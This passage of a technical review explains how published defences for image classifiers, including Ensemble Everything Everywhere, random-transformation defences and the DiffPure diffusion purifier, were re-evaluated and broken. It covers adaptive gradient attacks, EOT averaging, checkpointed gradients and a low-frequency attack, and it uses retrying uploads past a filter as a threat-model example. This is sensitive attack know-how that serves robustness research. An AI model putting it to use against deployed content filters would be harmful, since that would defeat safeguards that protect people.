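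| Layer C after both subtractions | −20 | 0 | −17 |
| CrossMax score (second largest) | 0 | −3 | −2 |

Averaging gives "frog", because one very confident layer outweighs the other two. CrossMax gives "ship".

The rule also makes gradients less useful. Each class's score depends on whichever layer happens to be k-th largest, and a small change to the picture can change which layer that is. Fort and Lakshminarayanan saw this as an advantage because the layer an attacker has to target keeps changing. k-Winners-Take-All had a similar effect on gradients, which stopped gradient attacks but didn't make the network robust.

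### Why it looked credible

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's best version without adversarial training combined three copies of the whole classifier. Under AutoAttack it scored 71.88% on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100, while the top RobustBench entries had 73.71% and 42.67%. Light adversarial training raised the scores to 78.13% and 51.28%.

These results were less reliable than they looked. The CIFAR-10 scores came from only 128 images, so a score near 78% has a standard error of about 3.7 percentage points, and the lead over the top entry was only 4.4 points. The final tests also used AutoAttack's mode for random defences, which here ran two versions of APGD but not Square Attack. The usual warning about bad gradients depends on Square Attack, so it could not appear.

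The gradients seemed to be better evidence. Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a plain grey image and changed it to raise the score of a class such as "apple". This produced a recognisable apple, whereas the same procedure on an ordinary network produces something like noise. When they attacked a picture of a pear with a very large bound, the attack drew an edge down the middle and turned the pear into two apples. They proposed that a model whose adversarial examples make sense to people will also be robust.

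Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) explain why this was persuasive in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. Adversarially trained networks often have gradients that produce recognisable images, and an attack that can draw an apple can evidently follow the loss, at least over long distances. But robust accuracy depends on what happens within 8 levels of the original picture, where the loss can still be very uneven. ME-Net's gradients also produced recognisable images, but ME-Net was only slightly robust.

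### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, check whether an attack is strong enough by planting an adversarial example and seeing whether the attack finds it. For each test picture, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose many random points well inside the allowed region and one or more on its edge, at distance ε from the picture.
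2. Run all these points through the defended network and record the values that reach its last layer.
3. Replace the last layer with a new one that has two outputs, and train it to separate the inner points from the edge points. Skip the picture if it can't separate them perfectly.
4. Attack the new network with the attack from the original evaluation, starting from the unaltered picture, which counts as an inner point.

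Every edge point lies within the bound and gets the other label, so at least one adversarial example exists. The score is the share of pictures on which the attack finds one, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%.

The test is too easy if the planted examples fill so much of the region that random guessing finds them. To check for this, the tester also runs a random attack with about as many tries as the attack being tested. Training on more inner points or placing the dividing line closer to the edge points makes the test harder. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack being tested finds nearly every planted example. If the random attack then does almost as well, the result is only weak evidence that the tested attack is effective.

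Eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed the test. One of the eleven found only 4% of the planted examples, because some of the network's layers kept updating their internal statistics during the attack. Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The attack then found every planted example, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

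The two evaluations that passed were also flawed. One pushed pictures away from the network's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test can't detect this error, since the modified network makes no mistakes on unaltered pictures. For the other evaluation, the test was too easy, since random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time. A pass is therefore only a minimum requirement. A failure means that the measured robustness isn't reliable, though the defence may still be strong.

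When Zhang and colleagues ran the test on Ensemble Everything Everywhere, the original evaluation passed only 60% of the time. The test had been available for two years, so the designers could have found the problem before publishing.

### The re-evaluation, step by step

Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its official code and plotted the loss around a picture. The surface was full of spikes. Fixing the random choices made it much smoother but left a large dip where an attack could get stuck. This suggested two problems, one from the randomness and one from the way the defence combined its predictions.

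They then changed the attack one piece at a time, with a bound of 8/255.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same with further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of two adapted attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

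Plain PGD did better than AutoAttack, probably because 500 steps average out some of the randomness.

The largest single drop came from removing CrossMax. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a simple average, made adversarial examples on that version, and tested them on the complete defence. The simpler version was easy to attack, but that could have been because CrossMax was the source of the robustness. In that case, the examples should have failed on the complete defence. Many of them succeeded, and they were more effective than examples made directly on the complete defence, so CrossMax had mainly been hiding the useful gradients.

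The tuning consisted of up to 400 steps, up to 100 gradients averaged per step, and a loss based on the difference between logits instead of cross-entropy. The second adapted attack used APGD, also on the version without CrossMax. It started with a bound of 24/255, then lowered it to 16/255 and finally to the real limit of 8/255, which let it find promising directions before it had to stay within that limit. On its own, this attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 13.8%.

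EOT seems to have mattered less than CrossMax, which isn't random. But the size of each drop depends on the order in which the changes were made, and the tuning step included much heavier averaging.

#### What 100 images can tell us

All these figures come from 100 test images. If p is the measured accuracy and n the number of images, the typical sampling error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.109\times0.891}{100}}\approx 0.031$$

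So accuracy under this attack on the full test set could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 19%. Zhang and colleagues report 10.9 ± 2.4%, but that margin measures how much the score varied over ten runs on the same images. It doesn't include the uncertainty from which images they picked.

This is precise enough for the main conclusion, because even 19% is far below 61.8% and well below what Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network scores under AutoAttack. But it is too imprecise to show whether 10.9% is really better than 11.3%.

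### The bug in the first attack

An earlier version of the re-evaluation reported accuracy close to zero, but its attack could change a picture by more than the 8 levels allowed. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round kept the picture within 8 levels of the previous round's result instead of the original picture. A pixel value that started at 100 could reach 108 after one round, 116 after two and 124 after three.

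*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes how Fort found the error. He wrote his own version of the attack, carefully tracked the size of the changes, and couldn't reproduce the published result. He then read the original code and measured changes of 8, 15.8, 23.6 and 30.5 levels after the first four rounds. Twenty rounds could in principle produce changes of 160 levels. One picture had changes of about 83 levels, which anyone could see. The researchers who developed the attack confirmed the mistake in December 2024 and published corrected results.

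Zhang and colleagues now recommend splitting the work between two programs. The first saves the finished adversarial examples to disk. The second, which shares no code with the attack, loads them, checks them against the original pictures and runs the defence. This check would have caught the error at once, because it only compares two pictures.

Fort still disagrees about how weak the defence is. He measured a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 under correctly bounded adaptive attacks, using a stronger version with predictions from all 54 layers. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test that version because the designers hadn't released it. An accuracy of 20% would still be less than half of the 48% first reported for the best version.

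He also questions whether every successful attack should count as a failure. At a lecture, he showed the audience two attacked pictures and a short list of classes. Most people called an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain, matching the model's labels. If a change of 8 levels turns a picture of a house into a picture of a road, the model's answer isn't wrong. But he used only two pictures and limited the choice of answers, so the demonstration doesn't show how often this happens, and Zhang and colleagues found that some of their adversarial examples had no recognisable meaning. The best RobustBench network still classifies most CIFAR-10 pictures correctly at the same bound, so ambiguous pictures are unlikely to explain a score of 11%.

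### How many gradients to average

EOT averages k gradients, and its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, so halving the error takes four times as many gradients. A tester who correctly chooses EOT can therefore still run a weak attack by averaging too few gradients.

Suppose the true slope at a pixel is μ and single gradients vary around it with a standard deviation of σ. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the average has the wrong sign with probability

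$$P(\text{wrong sign})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{k}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With μ = 1 and σ = 10, this gives:

| Gradients averaged | Typical error of the average | Chance of moving the pixel the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 46% |
| 20 | 2.2 | 33% |
| 100 | 1 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.1% |

With 20 gradients, the attack moves a third of such pixels in the wrong direction at each step. It may run out of steps before it reaches an adversarial example that a less noisy attack would have found. The tester then sees high robust accuracy, and adding more noise to the defence raises it further.

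No single number of gradients suits every defence. For Ensemble Everything Everywhere, Zhang and colleagues found no consistent improvement beyond 100, though they tested only 32 images. A tester can run the same experiment on any defence that uses randomness by raising the number of gradients until the accuracy stops falling.

#### Averaging over steps instead

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, asked whether EOT had been necessary in the first place. They repeated five published attacks that had used averaging, but took only one gradient per step. To compare the cost fairly, they counted the total number of gradients, which is the number of steps times the number of gradients per step. Four of the results were as follows:

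| Defence | Gradients with averaging | Success rate | Gradients without averaging | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| The Odds Are Odd | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

PGD without averaging still averages to some extent. If the steps are small, the picture hardly changes from one step to the next, so the errors in successive gradients partly cancel out. These defences simply weren't random enough to stop an ordinary attack. (k-Winners-Take-All isn't random at all, but the published attack had averaged over nearby points.)

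An attack using 500 gradients without averaging broke the fifth defence, stochastic activation pruning. This result is less certain because Gao and colleagues repeated the 2018 attack, which Dhillon and Carlini had already found to be much less effective against a correct version of the defence.

#### Defences with much more randomness

In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) studied the opposite case. Their defence makes several copies of a picture, applies a random sequence of operations such as blurring, rotation and colour changes to each, and averages the predictions. They chose from 33 kinds of operation and tuned the settings to make the defence as robust as possible. They tested it on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at 16/255.

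| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Imagenette accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| PGD with EOT | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| New attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

On Imagenette, a tester who used the recommended method for random defences would have overestimated robust accuracy by at least 64 points.

The new attack changed three things. Ordinary EOT computes the loss for each random copy and averages the losses. Sitawarin and colleagues averaged the logits first and then computed a single loss:

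$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f(t_i(x)),y\big)\quad\longrightarrow\quad L\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f(t_i(x)),\,y\Big)$$

They also gave more weight to the gradients passing through the network's shortcut connections, and used an optimiser that combines several running averages of past gradients. The first two changes made the gradients less noisy, and less noise was associated with stronger attacks throughout the study. The optimiser without the new loss left accuracy at 23%, while the other two changes without any running average left it at 51%. Even the full attack needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy levelled off.

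AutoAttack did worst partly because it stops attacking an image as soon as the network misclassifies it once. That makes sense for a deterministic network, but a randomized one may classify the same image correctly on the next run. A better attack continues until the network misclassifies the image on most runs.

Learned stand-ins for a defence's operations can also weaken an attack. The same team rebuilt BaRT, an earlier defence with many random operations. BaRT's designers had attacked it using BPDA, with small neural networks trained to imitate each operation. This attack left 52.3% accuracy on Imagenette. Replacing every operation with the identity left 36.5%, and using exact gradients wherever they existed left 25.2%. The small networks could move information by only about ten pixels, so they could not imitate an operation such as cropping a large picture.

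Adversarial training would have been a better choice than the tuned random defence. An ordinary adversarially trained network scored 37.1% on Imagenette in the same study. Training the random defence against a 50-step version of the new attack raised its score only from 6.3% to 8.7%, probably because 50 steps were too few to produce strong adversarial examples.

### Why training removes the protection

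Random operations make a network less accurate on ordinary pictures, so designers usually train it on randomly altered ones. The network learns to give the same answer whatever the random choice. Gao and colleagues point out that this undermines the defence. If the random step never changes the answer, the defended network has the same adversarial examples as the undefended one.

Gao and colleagues prove this trade-off in a simple setting. Each input is a single number x, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 around +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The best classifier uses the sign of x, and the attacker can move x by up to 1. The defence adds a random number θ with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The first two columns of figures below come from the paper's appendix, and multiplying them gives robust accuracy as a share of all inputs.

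| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct answers that survive the attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, sign of x | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Random step without retraining, sign of x + θ | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Random step with retraining, sign of x + θ − 1 | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Majority vote over many runs after retraining | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the middle column, where the random step seems to help at first, but retraining removes part of the gain and the majority vote the rest. In the last column, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right under attack never changes, so the random step only adds errors on clean inputs. The exact tie comes from the chosen bound. With a bound of 0.5, the share is 69% for the undefended classifier and 64% for the retrained one.

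Real networks are far more complicated, so this doesn't prove that every random defence is useless. But Gao and colleagues found the same pattern on real images, where training networks on randomly altered pictures made the defences less robust.

### Four ways to score a random classifier

A deterministic classifier is either right or wrong about an altered picture. A random one may be wrong on 30% of runs, and its robust accuracy then depends on the scoring rule:

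- **One draw.** Run the classifier once on each picture. This is cheap, but the result changes from one test to the next.
- **Average.** Run it several times and report the average accuracy. This estimates how often it is right on a single try.
- **Majority vote.** Run it several times and use the most common label. This is only fair if the real system also votes, since voting changes the defence.
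- **Worst-of-N.** Run it N times and count the picture as broken if any run is wrong.

If p is the chance of an error on one run and the runs are independent, the classifier is right on all N of them with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Here are the expected scores for three pictures, assuming that all wrong votes go to the same class:

| Chance of error per run | One draw or average | Majority of 11 runs | Worst of 10 runs |
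|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | about 100% | 60% |
| 30% | 70% | 92% | 3% |
| 60% | 40% | 25% | about 0% |
| All three pictures | 68% | 72% | 21% |

The same classifier and the same adversarial examples give a robust accuracy of anywhere from 21% to 72%.

The right choice depends on what the attacker can do. Suppose someone wants to get a banned picture past an upload filter that wrongly accepts it 30% of the time. One upload succeeds with probability 0.3, but at least one of ten uploads succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. On average the attacker needs just over three tries. Even with a 5% error rate, at least one of 45 uploads succeeds 90% of the time. Randomness makes the system less secure in this situation, because a deterministic filter returns the same result every time and resubmitting the file gains nothing.

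Averaging is reasonable when the attacker has only one chance, as with a camera that takes a single picture. Worst-of-N scoring fits any system that allows retries, and the tester should report N because the score can only fall as N grows. The tester should also score unaltered pictures the same way, because a classifier that is wrong about an unaltered picture on 5% of runs would fail worst-of-10 scoring 40% of the time without any attack.

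Researchers have mostly averaged results over repeated runs. Zhang and colleagues ran the defence ten times on each set of adversarial examples, as did Sitawarin and colleagues, who noted that counting an attack as successful after a single error might be more realistic in some settings. An attack designed for this worst-of-N scoring would also differ, since it only has to make the classifier wrong occasionally.

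The choice of counting rule probably also affected the claims for Ensemble Everything Everywhere. For the best CIFAR-100 version without adversarial training, Fort and Lakshminarayanan report a final accuracy of 48.16%, but only 37.32% after the second of AutoAttack's two attacks. This is probably because AutoAttack removes a picture from its count after a single error, while the higher figure comes from classifying the final attacked pictures again. By the stricter count, the defence would have been about five points behind the best RobustBench entry instead of more than five points ahead. Similar disagreements arose later over diffusion purifiers.

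### A 2026 defence tested with averaging

Random outputs remain a common defence against black-box attackers, who have to estimate gradients from the scores a model returns. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) argue that such defences only slow attackers down, because an attacker can average over repeated queries. Their method, Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD), changes the returned probabilities without randomness, so that the gradient an attacker would estimate from them points away from the useful direction while the top label stays the same.

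They compared GCD with two earlier defences, Random Logit Scaling (RLS) and AAA, on 1,000 ImageNet images. RLS multiplies the logits by a random number between 0.5 and 10, and AAA alters the scores to mislead attackers. The tests used two modified versions of Square Attack. One averages 10 outputs, and the other, Pendulum, reverses direction when it stops making progress.

| Defence | Attack success with averaging | Attack success with Pendulum |
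|---|---|---|
| RLS (random) | 36.2% | 23.6% |
| AAA | 21.9% | 40.5% |
| GCD | 24.0% | 30.1% |

Javeri and colleagues rank each defence by the more successful of the two attacks on it, which puts GCD first. Averaging was the better attack against RLS, as one would expect for a random defence. Averaging can't help against GCD, because ten queries with the same picture all return the same answer. The averaging test is therefore adaptive for RLS but not for GCD.

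An attack designed for GCD could ignore the altered scores and use only the top label, which the defence never changes. The attacker would then face the same network as if there were no defence, though such attacks usually need more queries. Javeri and colleagues tested only attackers who use scores, with at most 1,000 queries per picture in the main tests. GCD may well make score-based attacks harder, but we can't tell from the results how well it would work against an attacker who switched to labels.

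## DiffPure, a random and learned purifier

A *diffusion model* generates pictures by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to clean pictures before an ordinary classifier labels them. Their defence, DiffPure, makes random choices for every picture, as ME-Net does, and cleans with a learned model, as PixelDefend does. It scored about 71% on CIFAR-10 at a bound of 8/255, more than the best adversarially trained networks in their comparison. Attacks with better gradients have since reduced this to between 42% and 48%. Some published figures are as low as 10%, but much of that difference comes from counting successes differently.

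### How DiffPure cleans a picture

DiffPure uses a diffusion model that has already learned from clean pictures. In training, a program adds noise to each picture and the network learns to predict that noise. The defence then works in three steps:

1. Add noise. The picture x becomes √aₜ·x + √(1 − aₜ)·ε, where ε is random noise and aₜ falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure stops at step 100 of 1,000, where aₜ is about 0.90.
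2. Remove the noise. The diffusion model works back from step 100 to step 0.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

In one common version, each backward step is

$$x_{t-1}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\Big(x_t-\frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-a_t}}\,n(x_t,t)\Big)+\sigma_t z_t$$

Here n is the network's estimate of the noise in xₜ, and βₜ and σₜ are small constants. The last term adds a little fresh noise zₜ at every step, so cleaning one CIFAR-10 picture takes about 300,000 random numbers.

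### Why noise might remove an attack

Suppose an attacker raises a pixel's value from 100 to 108. After the first step, the original and attacked values are centred on about 101 and 109, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 levels. Nobody could reliably tell the two apart from that pixel alone.

Nie and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. Let pₜ be the distribution of clean pictures after t steps of noise, and qₜ the distribution of adversarial ones. Then

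$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)\le 0$$

where D_KL measures how different the two distributions are. With enough noise they become nearly identical, and the diffusion model should turn a picture from either one into a natural picture. Too much noise also wipes out the subject of the picture, so the designers have to choose a level in between.

The theorem gives the direction of the change but not how much of the attack is left at step 100. A rough measure is the sum of all 3,072 values, with the sign flipped for each value the attacker lowered. The attack contributes about 23,000 levels to this sum, while the noise typically contributes about 2,300 because most of it cancels out. The noise therefore hides the attack at each pixel but not the overall pattern, which a denoising network could still respond to.

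A second theorem limits how far the cleaned picture can be from the original clean one. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which proposes an improved version of DiffPure, points out that this limit is never smaller than the attacker's change. The limit therefore can't show that cleaning brings the picture closer to the original.

### The 2022 results

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack on 512 CIFAR-10 pictures, averaging 20 gradients per step. Its clean accuracy was 89.02%, and its robust accuracy was 70.64%, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design. DiffPure needs no retraining of the classifier and isn't specific to one kind of attack. Against an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values, its accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 4.8% for a network trained against bounded changes to pixel values.

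Earlier work on purifiers had mostly used black-box attacks or approximate gradients, but Nie and colleagues wanted to test DiffPure with adaptive attacks that used gradients through the whole defence. They also reported that DiffPure's accuracy under BPDA with EOT was 81.40%.

When they replaced the random backward steps with a deterministic version, clean accuracy rose slightly to 90.79%, but robust accuracy fell to 39.86%. They suggested that the randomness made the defence stronger. In hindsight the result looks more worrying, because the randomness could equally have made the attack weaker.

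### Why the gradients are hard to get

Kang, Song and Li (2023), in *DiffAttack*, give three reasons. The first is that DiffPure runs a network with tens of layers about a hundred times, so the gradient has to pass through thousands of layers, where it can vanish or explode.

The second problem is memory. Backpropagation normally stores every layer's internal values until it needs them, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. When Kang and colleagues tried an earlier team's code on 16 pictures at a time, it couldn't reach 30 steps on their graphics card.

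The third is randomness, which makes each gradient noisy and also hampers attacks that don't use gradients. DiffPure kept 82.81% accuracy under Square Attack, which uses no gradients, and 70.64% under a gradient-based attack. It therefore didn't show one of the usual signs of a masked gradient, which is a black-box attack beating a white-box one.

### Four kinds of gradient

BPDA with the identity function is the cheapest choice, but it works poorly for a purifier that redraws much of the picture.

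Nie and colleagues used the *adjoint method*. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the cleaning process follows a differential equation, and a second equation describes how the gradient changes along the same path. The attacker solves this second equation from the cleaned picture back to the noisy one, without storing anything in between. The resulting gradient is exact in theory, but a computer takes finite steps, and the errors can add up over a long path.

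A *surrogate process* removes the same amount of noise in far fewer steps, perhaps 5 or 10 instead of 100, so ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. The attacker gets exact gradients for the surrogate, which differs slightly from the real purifier.

*Checkpointing* gives exact gradients for the real one. The forward pass stores only the picture xₜ and the noise zₜ at each step. On the way back, the program recomputes one step D at a time, takes its gradient and frees the memory:

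$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t-1}}\cdot\frac{\partial D(x_t,z_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

A hundred stored CIFAR-10 images take up almost no space, so memory use hardly depends on the number of steps. The attack takes longer, though, because the attacker runs every step twice.

#### How much the choice matters

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) compared several of these on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They also tested GDMP, a variant of DiffPure that steers each backward step towards the input to keep the cleaned picture close to it.

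| Defence | Attack | Gradients | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | PGD with EOT | adjoint | 74.38% |
| DiffPure | PGD with EOT | surrogate | 46.84% |
| DiffPure | AutoAttack | surrogate | 63.60% |
| GDMP | PGD with EOT | BPDA | 75.59% |
| GDMP | PGD with EOT | surrogate | 24.06% |

The first two rows use the same attack on the same defence, so the 27.5-point difference comes from the gradients. AutoAttack did much worse than plain PGD, probably because it stops attacking an image after the first misclassification. This also weakened it against Sitawarin and colleagues' random defence. Lee and Kim therefore recommend PGD with EOT for diffusion purifiers, using exact gradients if they fit in memory and surrogate gradients otherwise.

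GDMP lost over 50 points. Staying close to the input preserves details of the picture, but it probably preserves the attacker's changes too.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026) later ran all four kinds against DiffPure in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. Their attack, MEFA, is PGD with checkpointed gradients. They saved the attacked pictures, cleaned each one 50 times with fresh noise and averaged the classifier's outputs.

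| Gradients | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 93.72% | 86.08% |
| Adjoint | 93.33% | 91.67% |
| Surrogate | 87.06% | 50.59% |
| Exact, by checkpointing | 93.33% | 41.76% |

Every row uses the same scoring, but the result varies by 50 points depending on the choice of gradient. The adjoint attack almost never succeeded, though Du and colleagues tested it on far fewer pictures than the others. The surrogate row isn't quite comparable either, because its clean accuracy was lower. When the exact attack used AutoAttack's step-size rule instead of fixed steps, accuracy under attack was 42.75%.

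Li and colleagues got a similar result with a larger classifier. Using exact gradients, 200 PGD steps and 20 averaged gradients per step, they measured a robust accuracy of 45.83%. Averaging 40 gradients gave 45.64%, and taking 400 steps gave 46.16%. More computation no longer strengthened this attack, which is some reason to trust the result. By this measure, DiffPure is about as robust as Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network.

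#### Mistakes in exact gradients

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reports errors in every earlier implementation of checkpointing it examined. Some implementations probably replayed each step at a slightly different time from the original run because a software library had rounded the time values. Others drew new random numbers for the replay, which can make the gradient wrong for guided purifiers. The code for these purifiers also left out the path by which the input affects the guidance.

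That missing path matters most for MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker needs the gradient of a gradient, which standard software doesn't track by default. The MimicDiffusion paper reported 92.67% robust accuracy. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing path and measured 25.78%, even when the defence took a majority vote over 128 cleaned copies.

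With corrected gradients, an attack of only 10 steps reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 48.05% on a single run, compared with an earlier published figure of 62.11%. GDMP's robust accuracy fell to 19.53%.

### Extra losses for the attacker

Kang and colleagues tried to solve the depth problem by changing the attack's goal. On its way through DiffPure, a picture passes every noise level twice, once as xₜ while the noise goes in and once as x′ₜ while it comes out. Their attack, DiffAttack, pushes these two versions apart as well as pushing the classifier towards a wrong label:

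$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[w(t)\,d(x_t,x'_t)\big]$$

Here d is a distance, and w(t) and λ are weights. The new term applies at many points along the chain, so part of the gradient follows a shorter path. DiffAttack reduced DiffPure's accuracy from 70.64% to 46.88%.

DiffHammer, a later attack, is based on the idea that only some random cleaning paths are vulnerable. It is designed to avoid misleading gradients from the others.

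Kassis and colleagues rebuilt both attacks with their corrected gradients and compared them with an ordinary attack with no extra loss. The defence took a majority vote over ten cleaned copies.

| Attack | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack | 39.45% | 16.8% |
| DiffAttack | 39.45% | 14.45% |
| DiffHammer | 38.28% | 25.39% |

DiffHammer's advantage on DiffPure is three pictures out of 256. In an ImageNet test, DiffAttack did clearly worse than the ordinary attack, leaving accuracy at 42.21% compared with 32.81%. The added losses seem to have been a way to cope with bad gradients. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues similarly found that simpler attacks beat the elaborate ones in the original papers.

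### Gradients or scoring?

DiffHammer's designers also switched to worst-of-N scoring, with ten runs per picture. Kassis and colleagues used this worst-of-10 rule alongside the majority vote, so their results for DiffPure separate the two effects:

| Gradients | Majority of 10 | Worst of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 72.27% | 32.81% |
| Exact | 39.45% | 17.19% |

Accuracy falls by 55 points from the top left to the bottom right. Changing the gradients accounts for 33 of those points if we do it before changing the scoring, and 16 if we do it after. The scoring change accounts for the other 22 or 39. There's no single correct split, because a lenient scoring rule helps a weak attack more than a strong one. BPDA hardly works on DiffPure by most measures, but it appears to break most of the images under worst-of-10 scoring.

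The rule also gives the attacker more tries than its name suggests. The program makes ten runs at every step of the attack and stops at the first error, so a 100-step attack gets up to 1,000 tries. If each run had a 0.5% chance of an error, 1,000 independent runs would have a 99% chance of producing at least one.

Du and colleagues warn that counting the first failed run overstates the attack's success, because it selects the picture on which the random noise happened to make the defence fail. They propose saving the attacked pictures and testing them again with fresh noise. When they did this with DiffAttack, DiffPure's accuracy was 55.49% on a single run and 61.57% averaged over 50 runs, compared with the published 46.88%. The test pictures may have differed, so some of the gap may have other causes.

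Averaging moved their own attack's result the other way, from 45.69% on a single run to 42.75%. Averaging strengthens whichever label most runs give, so it helps a strong attack but hurts one that relies on occasional errors.

Single runs are also unreliable measurements. In three trials on the same 60 pictures, Du and colleagues got 48.33%, 56.67% and 58.33%. With 50 runs per picture, the results ranged from 55.00% to 58.33%.

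Worst-of-N scoring fits an attacker who can retry, as with the upload filter described earlier, and Kassis and colleagues point out that someone sending spam can retry indefinitely. But the 17.19% is the share of pictures that survive a long series of attempts, while the 42.75% is the share that DiffPure labels correctly once averaging has removed most of the luck.

### Does the attack steer the purifier?

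Defenders have a theoretical reason to expect more from diffusion purifiers. If the network's noise estimates are accurate, the purifier has an exponentially small chance of returning an unnatural picture far from the input. An attacker would then have to find natural-looking pictures that the classifier mislabels, which should be much harder than fooling an undefended network.

Kassis and colleagues reject the premise because the denoiser is also a neural network, so an attacker can alter its outputs by altering its input, as with a classifier. They argue that an ordinary attack with correct gradients steers the cleaning process step by step until the purifier itself produces the adversarial picture.

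Their proof starts from the expected loss over the random paths that cleaning can take. They swap the gradient and the expectation, which shows that the attack's gradient runs through every call to the denoiser. They describe this as the attacker optimising the denoiser's parameters, but an attack changes only the denoiser's outputs. The theorem therefore shows that the purifier is part of what the attack optimises, but not that the attack will succeed or how much it can change the purifier's output.

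The experiments are better evidence. Correct gradients shouldn't have helped the attacker this much if the purifier returned every input to natural data. But DiffPure with a majority vote still classified 39.45% of the pictures correctly, so the attacker's control over the purifier at 8/255 is far from complete.

### Majority voting and the low-frequency attack

Kassis and colleagues themselves proposed the majority vote to repair DiffPure, since a single random run is a poor basis for a decision. An attacker must then get the picture misclassified on most runs instead of one. Voting over ten copies raised accuracy from 17.19% to 39.45%, but took ten times the computation per picture. On ImageNet at 4/255, voting raised accuracy from 12–21% to about 30%.

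They then looked for an attack that would still succeed against the vote. Ordinary attacks change each pixel separately. The added noise hides these changes well, but it is worse at hiding smooth changes over larger areas. Averaging over an 8 × 8 block of pixels shrinks noise of 41 levels to about 5, while a shift of 8 levels across the whole block stays at 8.

Their *low-frequency attack* adapts a method for removing watermarks. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, using different weights at every pixel, and learns the weights that do most to fool the defended classifier. It can also change pixels directly before this smoothing. The attack minimises

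$$L_{\text{attack}}(x')+c\cdot\max\{\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x')-0.05,\;0\}$$

where the first term is low when the defence mislabels the altered picture x′. LPIPS estimates how different two pictures look by comparing the internal values they produce in a trained network. The second term is zero as long as this difference is at most 0.05.

The attack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 2.73% and 3.13% on two CIFAR-10 classifiers, even with a majority vote over 128 purified copies of each input. On three ImageNet classifiers, with a smaller vote, it reduced robust accuracy to 0.00%. GDMP's robust accuracy never exceeded 0.39% under the attack.

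These results use a different threat model, which limits perceived difference but not how far a pixel value may move, so some pixels can change by much more than 8 levels. We therefore can't compare 2.73% with the 42.75% at 8/255 and conclude that the low-frequency attack is 40 points stronger. We also can't tell whether purification is unusually weak under this threat model. The limit may be too loose for any current defence, since accuracy was 0.78% when Kassis and colleagues put an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure. They took the limit of 0.05 from earlier work that had found such changes hard to notice, and didn't test it on people themselves.

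### The case for the defenders

An accuracy of 42% to 48% is still far more than the 0% of an undefended classifier, and DiffPure achieves it without adversarial training. Li and colleagues thought that a diffusion model trained for the job would do better. An ordinary diffusion model learns only from clean pictures with noise, while a purifier has to deal with adversarial ones. Their ADBM continues the training with an adversarial change δ in the picture. The ordinary training loss is ‖ε − n(xₜ, t)‖², and theirs is

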